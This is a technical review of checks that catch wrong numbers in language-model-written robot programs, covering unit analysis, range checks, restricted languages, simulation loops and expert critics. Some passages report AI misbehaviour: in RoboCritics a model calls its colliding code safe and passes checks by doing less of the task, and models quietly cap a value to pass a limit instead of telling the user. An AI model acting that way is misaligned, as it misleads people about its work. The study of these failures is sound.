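In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 42 simulated tasks, giving them camera images, the cameras' calibration and a set of robot tools. They looked for geometry errors, such as reversed coordinate transforms and mixed quaternion conventions, in the calculations that the models wrote and ran.

| Model | Calculations with such errors | Tasks completed |
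|---|---|---|
| Earlier Qwen models (3.5 to 3.7) | 47.3% to 81.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 8.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.5% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.7% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 37.5% |

The models in the first row also misread images, so geometry errors alone don't explain why they never succeeded. Among the other models, those with fewer geometry errors did not always complete more tasks. Qwen3.8-Flash made more than ten times as many geometry errors as GPT-5.6 Sol and completed more tasks, although the two GPT models had only one attempt per task. GPT-6.1 Sol made no geometry errors and still failed most tasks. The triangulation tool rejected 31.5% of GPT-6.1 Sol's requests because the points the model had marked in different images did not match.

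The nearest evidence on units comes from other kinds of code. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) had models plan an asteroid-mining campaign from a competition for spacecraft engineers. On an expert-written checklist with a maximum score of 26, the average score for the models' strategies rose from 9.3 with GPT-4-Turbo to 17.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no attempt produced a valid solution. Del Campo and colleagues attribute the failures to inconsistent units, errors in the start and end conditions of trajectories, and inefficient debugging, even though their prompt warned the agent about units.

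This mistake is easy to make with the competition's figures, which give speeds in kilometres per second, thrust in newtons and dates in days. A thrust of 0.6 N accelerates a 3,000 kg ship by 0.0002 m/s². If the program works in kilometres and skips the conversion, it makes the engine 1,000 times too strong.

*Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications* (2025) had models draw shapes for chip layouts with a library whose default unit is the micrometre. The prompts gave sizes in millimetres, and all the models had some trouble with this. Some ignored the requested unit. Others tried to convert but assumed the wrong default. Llama models tended to assume millimetres, Claude models sometimes assumed nanometres and GPT-4o occasionally assumed metres. For a 10 mm square, those assumptions would produce sides of 10 micrometres, 10 metres and 10 nanometres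 respectively. These are older models, but a newer one would also have to guess the unit if a robot function didn't document it.

### Dimensional analysis of robot software

People make unit errors too, and researchers built tools to find them well before language models wrote robot code. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes a tool for programs that run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which many robots use. These programs exchange data in standard messages whose documentation gives the units, so the `x` in a position message is in metres and the `x` in a velocity message is in metres per second. Ore and colleagues recorded the units of 246 such quantities once, in three to four days, and their tool could then check any program that used them.

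The tool reads a program without running it and works out a unit for each expression. Multiplication combines units, so a force times a distance gives newton metres. The tool reports a problem when the program adds or compares quantities with different units, or stores different units in the same variable. In the software of a robot called Romeo, it found a distance calculation that added metres to square metres. Another program added squared forces to squared torques.

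Ore and colleagues ran the tool on 213 open-source systems, with over 900,000 lines of code, and found inconsistencies in 11% of the systems. Of the tool's high-confidence reports, 87% were correct. The true share of systems with inconsistencies is probably higher than 11%, because the tool assigned units to only a small fraction of the variables outside the standard messages (Kate, Ore and colleagues, 2018).

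In *PhysFrame*, Kate, Chinn and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to reference frames, treating each variable's frame as part of its type. In 180 ROS projects, their system reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 (81%) were real. They sent 52 to the developers, who sent 18 replies and fixed or acknowledged 15 of the problems.

These tools work less well on the constants that a model writes, because a bare number has no unit. When Ore and colleagues' tool adds a known unit to an unknown one, it gives the sum the known unit. So it treats both `cup.x + 0.10` in the cup program and `cup.x + 100` as metres, although a model might write the second if it used millimetres for the offset. When the tool multiplies a known unit by an unknown one, it treats the result as unknown, so it can't determine the unit of the speed in `x_speed = 1.0 * error`. It could still catch a line that compares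 a distance with a contact force, as long as both come from sources with known units.

### Putting the unit into the interface

A designer can also change the control primitive so that the unit is harder to get wrong. The illustrative lines below are all meant to set a pitch of 90 degrees, but the first two are wrong.

```python
set_pitch(90)                    # function expects radians
set_pitch(pitch_rad = 90)        # unit in the NAME
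set_pitch(Angle.degrees(90))     # unit in the TYPE
set_pitch_deg(90)                # function CONVERTS degrees itself
```

Putting the unit in a variable name is easy and places it next to the number the model writes. But Python doesn't check the value against the name, so `pitch_rad = 90` runs without an error, and the mistake remains unless a reader notices it.

A unit-typed argument accepts only a value that comes with a unit. If the model writes a bare 90, the program stops with an error, which the model can read and fix before the robot moves. F# has such types built in, and the boost::units library adds them to C++, although programmers then have to convert their existing code. The model can still write `Angle.radians(90)` when it means 90 degrees, and the type check won't catch the mistake.

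If a primitive converts degrees to radians itself, the model doesn't have to. Yu and colleagues' functions could have taken degrees, since the form already used them. But a model may still convert the angle out of habit, and `set_pitch_deg(np.deg2rad(90))` would tilt the robot by 1.57 degrees instead of 90.

| Mistake | Unit in the name | Unit-typed argument | Conversion in the primitive | Dimensional analysis |
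|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 where radians belong | Visible to a reader | Stops a bare 90 | Avoids it | Misses it |
| Distance compared with a force | Visible to a reader | Stops it if sensor readings have types | Misses it | Finds it if both units are known |
| Roll and pitch swapped | Visible if the call names them | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Right turn instead of left | Visible if the name gives the direction | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
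| Robot coordinates used as room coordinates | Visible if the name gives the frame | Stops it only if types include frames | Avoids it if the function takes robot coordinates | Needs a tool such as PhysFrame |

The name `turn_left(speed)` would make the direction clear, just as `set_pitch_deg` makes the unit clear. Yuan and colleagues build several such decisions into their tools. Their functions use the same units for every robot, and an adapter for each robot translates the commands. The tools also store each camera image with the camera's calibration and the robot's state at that moment. Without this record, a program might apply the camera's new position to an old image. If the arm had moved the camera 5 cm sideways in between, the program would place the object 5 cm from where it is.

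A length can also have the right unit and direction but be measured from the wrong surface. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a suction gripper placed boxes on a pallet. The program set the release height 40 mm above the top of a 100 mm box, then used the same height for a 200 mm box. This put the release point 60 mm inside the taller box, and the suction cup did not let go. Every number was in millimetres and every target was within reach, so none of the safeguards in the table would have caught the error. The correct offset was 140 mm, which is the original 40 mm plus the 100 mm difference in box height.

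## Checks that read the program before it runs

Before running a program that Codex had written, Liang and colleagues' software searched it for import statements, for variables whose names begin with two underscores, and for calls to `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code. If it found none, it ran the program with access to the robot's functions.

This check protects the computer. An import could load a library that deletes files, and the other items are common ways around a ban on imports. The check does not limit the arm's motion, so `set_velocity(x=0.1)` and `set_velocity(x=100)` both pass. Zhou and colleagues also check their RAPID programs before running them on a virtual controller, but only for balanced delimiters and leftover template placeholders, so a release height 60 mm inside a box passes too.

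A check for physical plausibility has to examine the numbers in a program. Liang and colleagues' software already parsed each program into a syntax tree to find functions that Codex had called but not yet written. That tree also contains every constant, so a plausibility check could use it.

### Comparing each argument with a range

A static check reads a program without running it. Suppose a model writes this program to place the gripper 8 cm behind a cup.

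```python
cup = get_position("cup")
fast = 2.0                            # SPEED (m/s)
move_gripper_to(x = cup.x - 0.008,    # OFFSET: should be 0.08 (m)
                y = cup.y,
                z = 0.03,
                speed = fast)
```

An engineer has already written down the allowed range for each argument of `move_gripper_to`. The check then takes four steps.

1. It parses the program. Python's `ast` module turns the text into a tree in which every call, argument and number is a separate item. A program with a syntax error fails here.
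2. It finds each call to a control primitive and matches the values to the argument names. If the model wrote `move_gripper_to(0.5, 0, 0.03, 2.0)`, the check would need the function's definition to know that 2.0 is the speed.
3. It works out each value. The 0.03 is in the call itself, and for `fast` the check looks up the earlier line. The cup's position is unknown until the robot runs, so the check uses every position the cup could have on the table, here 0.30 to 0.80 m in x and −0.30 to 0.30 m in y.
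4. It compares the result with the allowed range.

| Argument | Possible values | Allowed range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 0.292 to 0.792 m | 0.20 to 0.85 m | Passes |
| `y` | −0.30 to 0.30 m | −0.40 to 0.40 m | Passes |
| `z` | 0.03 m | 0.01 to 0.60 m | Passes |
| `speed` | 2.0 m/s | 0.01 to 0.25 m/s | Rejected |

The check flags the speed but not the wrong offset. With the correct offset of 0.08, `x` would lie between 0.22 and 0.72 m, which also passes, so the check doesn't distinguish the two programs. After the model corrects the speed, the offset is still wrong and the gripper comes down on the cup.

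The engineer could add a range for the offset itself, such as 0.05 to 0.15 m, which would catch 0.008. But the check would need to identify this number as a clearance, and the right clearance depends on the object. For the saucepan discussed earlier, 0.08 would pass but is still too small.

If the third step looked only for plain numbers in the call, it would miss `fast`. It would also miss `speed = -0.5`, because Python's syntax tree stores that value as a minus sign applied to 0.5.

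### Values known only at run time

Interval analysis, which computes with ranges of possible values, can also reject good programs. The cup-pushing program sets the speed with `x_speed = 1.0 * error`, where the error is the goal position minus the cup's current position. If the cup can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80 m, the goal lies between 0.40 and 0.90 m, and the difference between −0.40 and 0.60 m. The check therefore reports a possible speed of 0.60 m/s and rejects the program. The error actually starts at 0.10 m and shrinks, but the analysis does not track that the goal was computed from the same cup's position.

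The engineer can instead put the check inside the primitive, which receives the actual value when it is called. The primitive can then reduce an excessive speed to the limit or refuse the call. Reducing the speed keeps the robot moving, but a time limit chosen for 2.0 m/s may run out before the robot finishes the movement at 0.25 m/s. Refusing the call produces an error message that the model can use to correct the code, but the robot may stop while holding a cup in the air.

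### A smaller language with its own compiler

*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a system that combines checks before and during the run. The model writes in a small robot language instead of Python, though conditions and loops work the same way. Its commands include `forward 3;`, `goto 0, 0, 90;` and `grasp "bottle";`. The `set_grip` command, which opens the gripper, takes a number from 0.0 to 0.8. None of the listed commands takes a speed, a force or a stiffness, so the model chooses mostly distances, angles and coordinates.

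A compiler first checks the program's spelling and grammar. It then checks that each variable exists, that any command another one depends on comes before it (the robot must start its mapping software before `goto`), and that each argument has the right type and lies in its valid range. For each mistake, it sends the model the line, the faulty fragment and the cause. The compiler continues past the first mistake, so the model can fix several at once.

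The remaining checks need a map, which is incomplete when the robot enters a house. VeBot tests each instruction against what the robot knows so far, and the robot runs only the part of the program that has passed. `forward 3` fails if there is only 2 m of free space, and `grasp` fails if the object is out of reach. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot drives to the nearest mapped point it can reach, updates the map, and resumes checking.

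Nie and colleagues tested five models on 35 simulated household tasks. VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of them with every model, and none of the three other methods reached 60%. They also ran 15 tasks on a real wheeled robot with an arm. The table shows the success rates of the weakest and strongest models on those 15 tasks.

| Method | Qwen-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Python, one attempt (as in Code as Policies) | 20% | 40% |
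| Python, with error messages returned to the model | 33% | 47% |
| Python, with error messages and model-written assertions | 33% | 53% |
| VeBot | 80% | 93% |

All methods except the first allowed up to five rounds of correction. VeBot changes the language, the error messages and the run-time checks together, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

Nie and colleagues count a task as successful if the program runs without program errors or run-time failures such as collisions. A robot that turns 90 degrees left when the user said right would still count as successful if it avoided those failures. The figures are therefore good evidence that VeBot prevents these failures, but not that the numbers in its programs match the request.

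### Simulating the program in words

Catching a direction error requires comparing the program with the request. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use language models to do this in *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*. One model writes the program, and another reads it and describes in prose the path the robot would take. An evaluator model compares the description with the task, and the first model corrects any mismatch before the program runs.

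In one example, a drone facing north has to fly a square with 5 m sides, moving forward first. The first program added 5 to the drone's Y coordinate. The description was of a 5 m flight in the positive Y direction. The evaluator pointed out that this was east, and the next program added 5 to X instead. A range check would have accepted both programs.

The accuracy figures come from comparisons with conventional drone simulators, not with real flights. Wang and colleagues took correct programs for 20 tasks and checked whether the descriptions matched the motion. Descriptions from OpenAI's o3-mini were right 97.5% of the time, and those from o4-mini 100%. They then tested the evaluator on programs with deliberate mistakes. It judged and explained 90% of these correctly with o3-mini and 91.7% with o4-mini.

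In the AirSim simulator, the full method completed 85% of tasks with o3-mini and 90% with o4-mini, about the same as a method that ran every draft in the simulator. When a model compared the code with the task directly, without first describing the path, success fell to 43% with o3-mini and 33% with o4-mini. On a real drone and ground vehicle, each tested on eight tasks, the method succeeded in 87.5% to 91.7% of runs.

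The prompt tells the model to judge the code and ignore its comments, which is sensible given the wrong comments in CaP-X. It also defines positive Y as east, but the longest example printed with it describes adding 5 to Y as flying west and subtracting 5 as flying east. The models still described nearly all the paths correctly, so they may have followed the axis definition rather than the example, or the printed prompt may contain a copying error.

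In this setup, a flight command contains only a position. The tests provide little information about speeds and none about forces or stiffness. The description also assumes that the drone goes exactly where the program sends it, and ignores wind and momentum.

### An audit of steel-mill controllers

The most thorough audit of constants inside more complicated control code comes from outside robotics. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used language models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a mill thins a heated slab over several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how many millimetres to remove, how long to wait and how fast to turn the rolls. All the results come from a simulator.

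The audit starts with 29 checks on the syntax tree, which look for forbidden imports, unguarded divisions, missing return values and similar faults. Three of them check output bounds of 0 to 50 mm for a reduction, 1 to 120 seconds for a wait, and 1 to 6 on a fixed scale for roll speed. Interval analysis then tracks the range of possible values through the arithmetic, a theorem prover tries to prove that rules hold for all valid inputs, and the audit runs the controller on 207 test inputs. The whole audit takes about 0.05 seconds per controller.

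For all 174 controllers, the prover established that a pass never makes the slab too thin, never exceeds the mill's reduction limit and never has a negative reduction. For 55% of the controllers, interval analysis could not confirm that the reduction stays within bounds.

The best controller passed every safety rule but got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and had to reach 2 mm. The largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm, which was 0.000015 mm too little to finish in one pass. The controller requested a 0.5 mm pass instead. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same thickness and the controller repeated the request until the attempt ended. Siboni and colleagues suggest adding a rule that the controller must remove at least 1 mm whenever it can.

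The audit's rules cover the commands but not the resulting forces, so valid commands could still make the mill exceed its force or torque limits. Over 81 test jobs, the best controller exceeded them 13 times, compared with 4 for a simple hand-written one.

An early version of the audit tool wrongly flagged 22 controllers. It also produced invalid proofs for 63 controllers that a thicker slab gets a larger reduction, because the proofs used an old value that the code no longer used. The best controller was among the 63, and it breaks the rule. In one case it removes 2.0 mm from a slab 7.00 mm thick but only 0.7 mm from one 7.05 mm thick.

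Rolling is an easier setting for such checks than robot manipulation. The controller reads ten named quantities and sets three, each with a fixed range, and the simulator lists the reductions allowed at that moment. A robot arm has no such list, and whether a gripper height of 3 cm is safe depends on what is on the table, which can change while the program runs.

### What the model itself refuses

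A language model can also act as a check while it writes, by refusing an unsafe request or adding a safety margin. *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2024) tested this in the AirSim simulator with over 400 drone instructions and seven models that are now several generations old. The instructions included ordinary requests, such as following a path, and requests that would have broken flight rules, such as exceeding the speed limit. GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply fitted the instruction.

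| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Rule-breaking avoided | Replies without code errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 31% | 99% |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 44% | 99% |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 81% | 47% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 66% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 69% | 85% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 56% | 78% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19% | 91% | 66% |

The models whose code flew the drone best also broke the most rules. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training data that favors working code over safe code. Part of the pattern probably has a simpler explanation, which is that the score counts violations and a program that crashes before take-off has none. Llama 2's code looks safe partly because it could seldom fly the drone.

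The trade-off also depended on the prompt. When Tang and colleagues added examples of safe replies, GPT-3.5 avoided 66% of violations and completed 94% of ordinary tasks. When they told Gemini Pro to think about harm and regulations first, it avoided more violations, reaching 94%, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 81% to 56%.

Both prompts helped much less with accidentally unsafe requests, such as a request to take off, fly above a car and land. The two larger CodeLlama models refused or adjusted only about 42% of these. The published collision scores combine accidents with requests to cause harm, so they can't show how often each model would have had an accident.

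One of the safety examples has a fault that a range check would miss, because the number itself is reasonable. To keep the drone 5 m above a crowd, the code uses Python's `+=` to add the offsets 0, 0 and 5 to the crowd's position. According to the prompt, the position is a list, and `+=` on a list appends the new numbers, so the altitude doesn't change. A flight function that reads only the first three numbers would send the drone into the crowd.

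### Free code or a form to fill in

Static checks are easier when the model has fewer ways to produce a number. In *RisConFix* (2025), a model repairs the settings of an unstable drone. The prompt lists each setting's minimum, maximum, step size and current value, and the model returns only setting names and new values. Software can check these against the list without parsing a program or estimating what a camera might measure.

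| | Free Python | Restricted language (VeBot) | Fixed arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Any calculation or loop | Listed commands, with conditions and loops | One value per argument |
| Checking a range | Requires tracing values through the code | Simple for plain numbers, harder for calculated ones | A direct comparison |
| Using a measurement | The model writes the formula | The model writes the formula | The primitive has to do it |
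| Behaviour nobody programmed | Possible | Only by combining commands | Not possible |

Limiting a model to filling in arguments can make its constants worse. In free code, the model can calculate an offset from the object's measured radius, but on a form that accepts only numbers, it has to guess the whole offset. A designer can avoid this by letting the form take an object's name and a clearance, and having the primitive look up the radius. None of these studies compares the three approaches on the same tasks with the same limits.

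### Who sets the range

The allowed ranges come from the engineer who wrote the primitive, the manufacturer or a regulator, and they can conflict. Tang and colleagues' prompt allows drone speeds of 1 to 50 m/s but also gives the legal maximum as 44.7 m/s. A request to fly at 110 mph (49.2 m/s) is within the allowed range but over the legal maximum.

Published ranges can also be wrong. *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021) searches for "range specification bugs", errors in the stated ranges of drone settings. A value inside a faulty range can make a drone unstable or crash it. According to the paper, flight software may also reject a bad setting before take-off but accept it in the air, so a check has to cover every point at which a program can change the value.

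A check with a single limit also treats every value below it as equally safe. *RoboCritics* (2026), which works on execution traces, gives a warning when a joint exceeds the recommended speed and an error when it exceeds the robot's maximum.

The model's response to a rejection also needs checking. In security research, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models tend to follow a warning even when the task requires the behaviour it flags, which breaks the program. A robot program could fail in the same way. If a jar lid needs 12 N and the limit is 10 N, a model told to stay within the limit may write 10. The program then passes the check, but the lid stays on. It would be better to tell the user that the task exceeds the limit.

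A value within the correct range can still be wrong for the situation. A grip of 15 N suits a metal can but crushes a paper cup, and the code may call both "cup". A speed of 0.20 m/s is fine for an empty mug but may spill a full one. The order of the commands matters too. Tang and colleagues' prompt bans flying where x is between −30 and −70 and y is between −100 and −160. A drone flying from (−50, −90) to (−50, −170) starts and ends outside this zone but spends 60 m of the flight inside it. To catch this, a check would have to calculate the path between the two points.

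## Checks that run the program in simulation

A simulator can calculate the path between those two points. If the drone flies at 10 m/s and the simulator records its position ten times a second, about 60 records lie inside the forbidden zone, and a short test finds them. These records are an execution trace, the positions, speeds and contacts that a robot program produces when it runs. A trace includes the effects of each number, so it can expose faults that are not visible in the program's text.

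### From a failed run to a new program

Testing in simulation usually works as a loop.

1. The model writes a program.
2. A simulated robot runs it, and software records the trace.
3. Tests compare the trace with the robot's limits and the goal of the task.
4. If a test fails, the software tells the model what went wrong and where.
5. The simulator resets the scene, and the model writes a new program.

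*CoEnv* (2026) uses this loop for tasks with two or three robot arms. It rebuilds the real workspace in a physics simulator from depth-camera images. Claude Code then writes a complete program and can revise it for up to ten rounds. The feedback lists where collisions happened and which sub-goals the arms missed. The program can also save the scene and several camera views at a risky moment, such as just before a grasp.

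Richer feedback seems to help. On ten simulated tasks, *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025) compared programs written in one attempt with programs repaired using execution logs, either alone or with comments from a vision-language model. Feedback raised the median success rate, and adding the comments consistently improved results further. In CaP-X, too, models did best when given a written description of what had changed.

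### Faults that a range check misses

The table gives four illustrations, using the allowed ranges from the cup example in the previous section.

| In the program | Why a range check accepts it | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Target at x = 0.85 m, y = 0.40 m | Each coordinate is within its range | The point is 0.94 m from the base, too far for an arm with a reach of 0.85 m |
| Straight move across a table | Both end points are clear | The forearm hits a kettle halfway |
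| Hand speed of 0.25 m/s, 5 cm from the axis of the base joint | The speed is at the allowed maximum | The base joint has to turn at 286 degrees per second, too fast for many arms |
| Gain of 30 | The number is below an upper limit of 50 | The arm swings further from the target each time |

Running the program tests the gain together with the correction rate. At ten corrections a second, a gain of 30 makes the swings grow, as in the cup example. At a hundred a second, each correction removes 30% of the error, so the arm settles on its target. A range for the gain is therefore valid for only one correction rate. The simulator has to use the real robot's rate, because a program can pass at a hundred corrections a second and then fail on a controller that makes ten.

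### Testing positions before writing the code

A simulator can also test numbers before they enter a program. *ModuLoop* (Yoon, Lee and Sim, 2026) does this for hand-eye calibration, which works out how a camera's coordinates relate to a robot's. The arm moves a printed marker to several positions, and software compares where the robot puts the marker with where the camera sees it. If the model chooses a position that the arm can't reach, the run fails.

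The model proposes a set of positions, and software discards any that it can't find joint angles for. The simulator, Isaac Sim, then tries to move the arm to each remaining position and sorts the positions into three lists: reachable, collision and unreachable. The lists go back into the model's prompt, and the process repeats until there are enough reachable positions. The model then writes the calibration program.

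| How the reachable positions were found | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calculation from the arm's dimensions and joint limits | 56.67% |
| The same calculation, with joint angles checked on the real robot | 83.33% |
| Simulation | 100% |

These figures would fit 17, 25 and 30 correct positions out of 30. The calculation ignores collisions, so it accepts points where the arm would hit itself or the table.

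After this step, the model debugs its program on a real UR3 arm, not in simulation. If the program crashes or the calibration is inaccurate, the model analyses the result and revises the code, for up to ten attempts. To test a guess about the cause, it can also add probes, which are lines that print intermediate values. Yoon and colleagues ran each version 30 times with GPT-4o and required an error below 2 cm.

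| Version | Ran without code errors | Met the 2 cm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Program written in modules, no debugging | 23% | 7% |
| With debugging | 73% | 60% |
| With debugging and probes | 97% | 87% |

The gains in this table come from debugging on the arm, because the simulation checks were already complete. The median error of the full version was a little over 1 cm, which is enough to spoil a precise grasp. In the printed examples, the model fixed a mismatch between library versions and aligned the depth image with the colour image, so neither repair corrected a badly chosen constant.

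In the pick-and-place tests that followed, trial runs could have caused collisions, so the model only reviewed its code against a checklist. Average success over five tasks was 39% for code from a single prompt, 70% for modular code and 87% after the review. The lowest score after review was 60%, for "Move the red block next to the blue block", where the model has to choose a distance that counts as "next to".

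### Repairs from an industrial controller's errors

Zhou and colleagues tested their RAPID programs in RobotStudio, ABB's simulation software, which runs a virtual copy of the robot's controller. Before the model writes a program, their system searches ABB's programming manual and 106 tested programs from a vehicle manufacturer for relevant passages. After the structural check, a semantic review checks the program for the tools, coordinate frames, signals and movements the user asked for. The system then runs the program and returns the controller's errors, joint angles, signals and object positions to the model.

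Without the search, the model wrote five complete programs, but only one passed a check of its content. With the search, all 21 programs passed the structural check, but four of the ten that received a semantic review had faults, including missing approach or retreat movements and a speed or corner rounding too high for the task.

The paper gives no overall success rate before and after simulation. *Automating Flexible Manufacturing* (Zhou, 2026), the master's thesis the paper is based on, counts the runs for individual tasks, and the paper adds details on the pyramids.

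| Task | Runs until success | Faults found by running |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a star in a circle, in two places | 6 | Wrist near a singularity, fourth joint beyond its limit |
| Draw "2" | 2 | The pen drew a closed heart shape |
| Draw "3" | 2 | An arc was longer than the 240 degrees allowed |
| Draw "4", "5" and "34" | 1 each | None |
| Sort boxes of two heights | 11 | Release height too low, third joint beyond its limit |
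| Stack a small pyramid | 1 | None |
| Stack 14 orange boxes | 1 | None |
| Stack 14 green boxes | At least 4 | Targets out of reach, fifth joint beyond its limit |

Five of these ten tasks worked on the first run, and the other five worked after repair. Some fixes carried over to later tasks. After the model split the arcs of the "3" into quarter circles, it used the same pattern for the "5", which worked on the first run. According to the thesis, the number of runs fell from six on the first task to one by the fifth experiment. But the third experiment, sorting the boxes, took 11 runs, and the green pyramid needed repairs again at the end.

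The star drawing shows how one repair can cause the next fault. At first, the drawing lay at a height of 0, where two axes of the wrist lined up. In this pose, called a singularity, a small movement of the hand can require very fast joint movement. The model raised the drawing by 200 mm and added an instruction for passing singularities, which drove the fourth joint beyond its limit. After three more repairs, the fifth run failed because the previous run had left that joint at 159.4 degrees, close to its limit of 160. The model fixed this by starting the program with a move to a home position. *CoEnv* resets the scene before every run, so no run starts from the position where the last one ended.

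A second fault can also make a correct number look wrong. The taller boxes needed the release offset of 140 mm described earlier. In the third run, the model apparently tried that value by adding 100 mm, but the third joint went out of range. The model then tried smaller offsets for several runs, which left the suction cup inside the box.

### Reading values from the scene

The system found the right offset by reading the box's height from the simulated scene instead of copying a number that suited a different box. The Python code below shows the difference, with lengths in millimetres.

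```python
release_z = pallet_top + 140              # HARD-CODED for a 100 mm box
release_z = pallet_top + box.height + 40  # height READ from the scene
```

The second line gives 140 mm for the orange box and 240 mm for the green one. The 40 mm clearance is still a constant, but it no longer depends on the product. For the orange pyramid, the system read the box size and the existing coordinate frames from RobotStudio, calculated the height of each layer, and succeeded on the first run.

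A correctly calculated target can still be out of the robot's reach. With the same clearance, the top box of the orange pyramid needs a release height of 340 mm above the pallet, and the top green box needs 640 mm. The green boxes also went to a different pallet, and some targets were out of reach until the model adjusted the position and approach height.

In another test, Zhou moved the program for drawing "34" to a larger robot. This robot can't reach points within about 850 mm of its base, and the drawing's coordinate frame was 400 mm from the base. The model read the new robot's working range, moved the frame to 1,200 mm and made the numerals three times as large. The program worked on its first run.

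All these results come from simulation. People also prepared the robot cell, the tools and the documents, and decided when to run a correction.

### Expert-written tests of the trace

*RoboCritics* adds five tests, called critics, to a web page where a person asks GPT-4o to program a UR3e arm. Each critic encodes a rule from robotics experts and returns "OK", a warning or an error.

| Critic | Warning | Error |
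|---|---|---|
| Space | The arm uses more than 50% of the allowed workspace | The arm leaves the workspace |
| Collision | The gripper comes within a set distance of an object | The gripper overlaps the object |
| Joint speed | A part of the arm exceeds the recommended 1 m/s | It exceeds the robot's maximum |
| Gripper pose | The gripper moves fast in the direction its fingers point | The same, at a higher score |
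| Pinch point | Two parts of the arm come close enough to trap a hand | They come closer still |

The speed critic divides the distance a part of the arm moves between two records by the time between them. If the elbow moves 3 cm in 20 milliseconds, its speed is 1.5 m/s, so the critic gives a warning.

When a critic finds a problem, the user sees an explanation and a "Fix" button. Clicking the button sends the model the explanation and a suggestion, such as reducing the speed of a particular movement. The model then rewrites the program, which the user can read and run again. For speed warnings, the model kept adjusting the argument of a `reduce_speed` function until the warnings stopped, so it found the value by trial and error.

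Putting the same rules in the prompt worked less well than running the critics on the trace. Over three tasks, the model stopped after an average of 2.3 attempts when it checked its own code, and its programs scored 6.3 out of 10. With the critics, it used all five attempts and scored 7.7. When the model checked its own code, it often described its program as safe even though the arm collided with something or moved too fast. Neither version solved the pinch-point problem, partly because the available functions gave the model few ways to change the arm's posture.

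In the user study, 18 people each programmed three tasks, with or without the critics. The critics raised the average score from 5.56 to 6.78 on recycling and from 5.44 to 6.67 on sorting. On preparing breakfast, the score rose from 3.89 to 5.56, but this difference could be due to chance. The score adds up the results of the same five critics, so the group that had the critics was working with the tests later used to grade it. The score also doesn't measure whether the robot finished the task.

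Ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly. Some participants clicked the button without studying the changes, and others found the fixes too cautious. One described a robot that got stuck avoiding an object it could have moved over, which shows that a program can pass the critics' checks by doing less of the task.

### Finding missing facts about the scene

A simulator needs an accurate description of the scene. If a real drawer is locked but the simulated one is not, a program that pulls the handle will pass the check and then fail on the robot. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents NeSyRo, a system that looks for such missing facts before the robot starts the task. NeSyRo adds logical checks and small exploratory actions to the Code as Policies approach.

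The model writes a specification of the task along with the program. A solver, software that tests whether logical conditions can all be true at once, checks the program against the specification and reports any part that violates it, such as a wrong argument. The model revises the program until it passes.

The system then examines each skill in the program, such as opening a drawer, and calculates a confidence score

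$$C = p \times l,$$

where $p$ comes from how probable a language model finds that step in the current situation, and $l$ is 1 if a planner finds that the step's conditions hold and 0 if not. If the score is below a threshold, the model writes a short probe program to find the missing fact, for example by checking whether the drawer is locked. The probe goes through the same checks before it runs, and the model then rewrites the uncertain step.

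The table compares this system with Code as Policies. The simulation figures are averages over four types of task.

| Test | Code as Policies | NeSyRo |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all facts available | 72.5% | 86.3% |
| Simulation, more than half the essential facts missing | 17.5% | 61.3% |
| Real arm, some facts missing | 10.6% | 57.5% |
| Irreversible actions on the real arm | 53 | 7 |

The gain is largest when facts are missing, as expected if it comes mostly from the probes. The gain also appears with stronger models. On long tasks with missing facts, success rose from 10% to 45% with GPT-4o-mini and from 45% to 75% with o3.

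These checks cover logic and facts, but not whether a movement is precise enough. In real-world tasks that began in a dark room, the robot had to press a light switch, and the success rate was only 20%, even when the system received every fact at the start. Ahn and colleagues attribute this mainly to the arm not pressing the switch accurately enough.

### A push that passes at the wrong friction

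A simulator also has its own constants, and a program can pass because one of them is wrong. Suppose a robot must move a wooden block 10 cm across a table, to within 1 cm. The program pushes the block at 1.0 m/s for 4 cm and then stops the gripper, so the block slides the rest of the way. The program passes because the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8. The real value is 0.4, so the real block would slide too far.

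This calculation assumes that the table is level, the arm reaches its speed and stops instantly, and the block does not tip or turn. After the gripper stops, the block keeps sliding, as the cup did when the gain was too high. It slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is 1.0 m/s, regardless of its mass.

| | Simulator, $\mu = 0.8$ | Real table, $\mu = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance pushed | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
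| Distance slid | 6.4 cm | 12.7 cm |
| Total | 10.4 cm | 16.7 cm |
| Result | Passes | Overshoots by 6.7 cm |

Halving the friction doubles the sliding distance. No test of the simulated trace could detect this fault, because the whole trace is correct for a table with a friction coefficient of 0.8.

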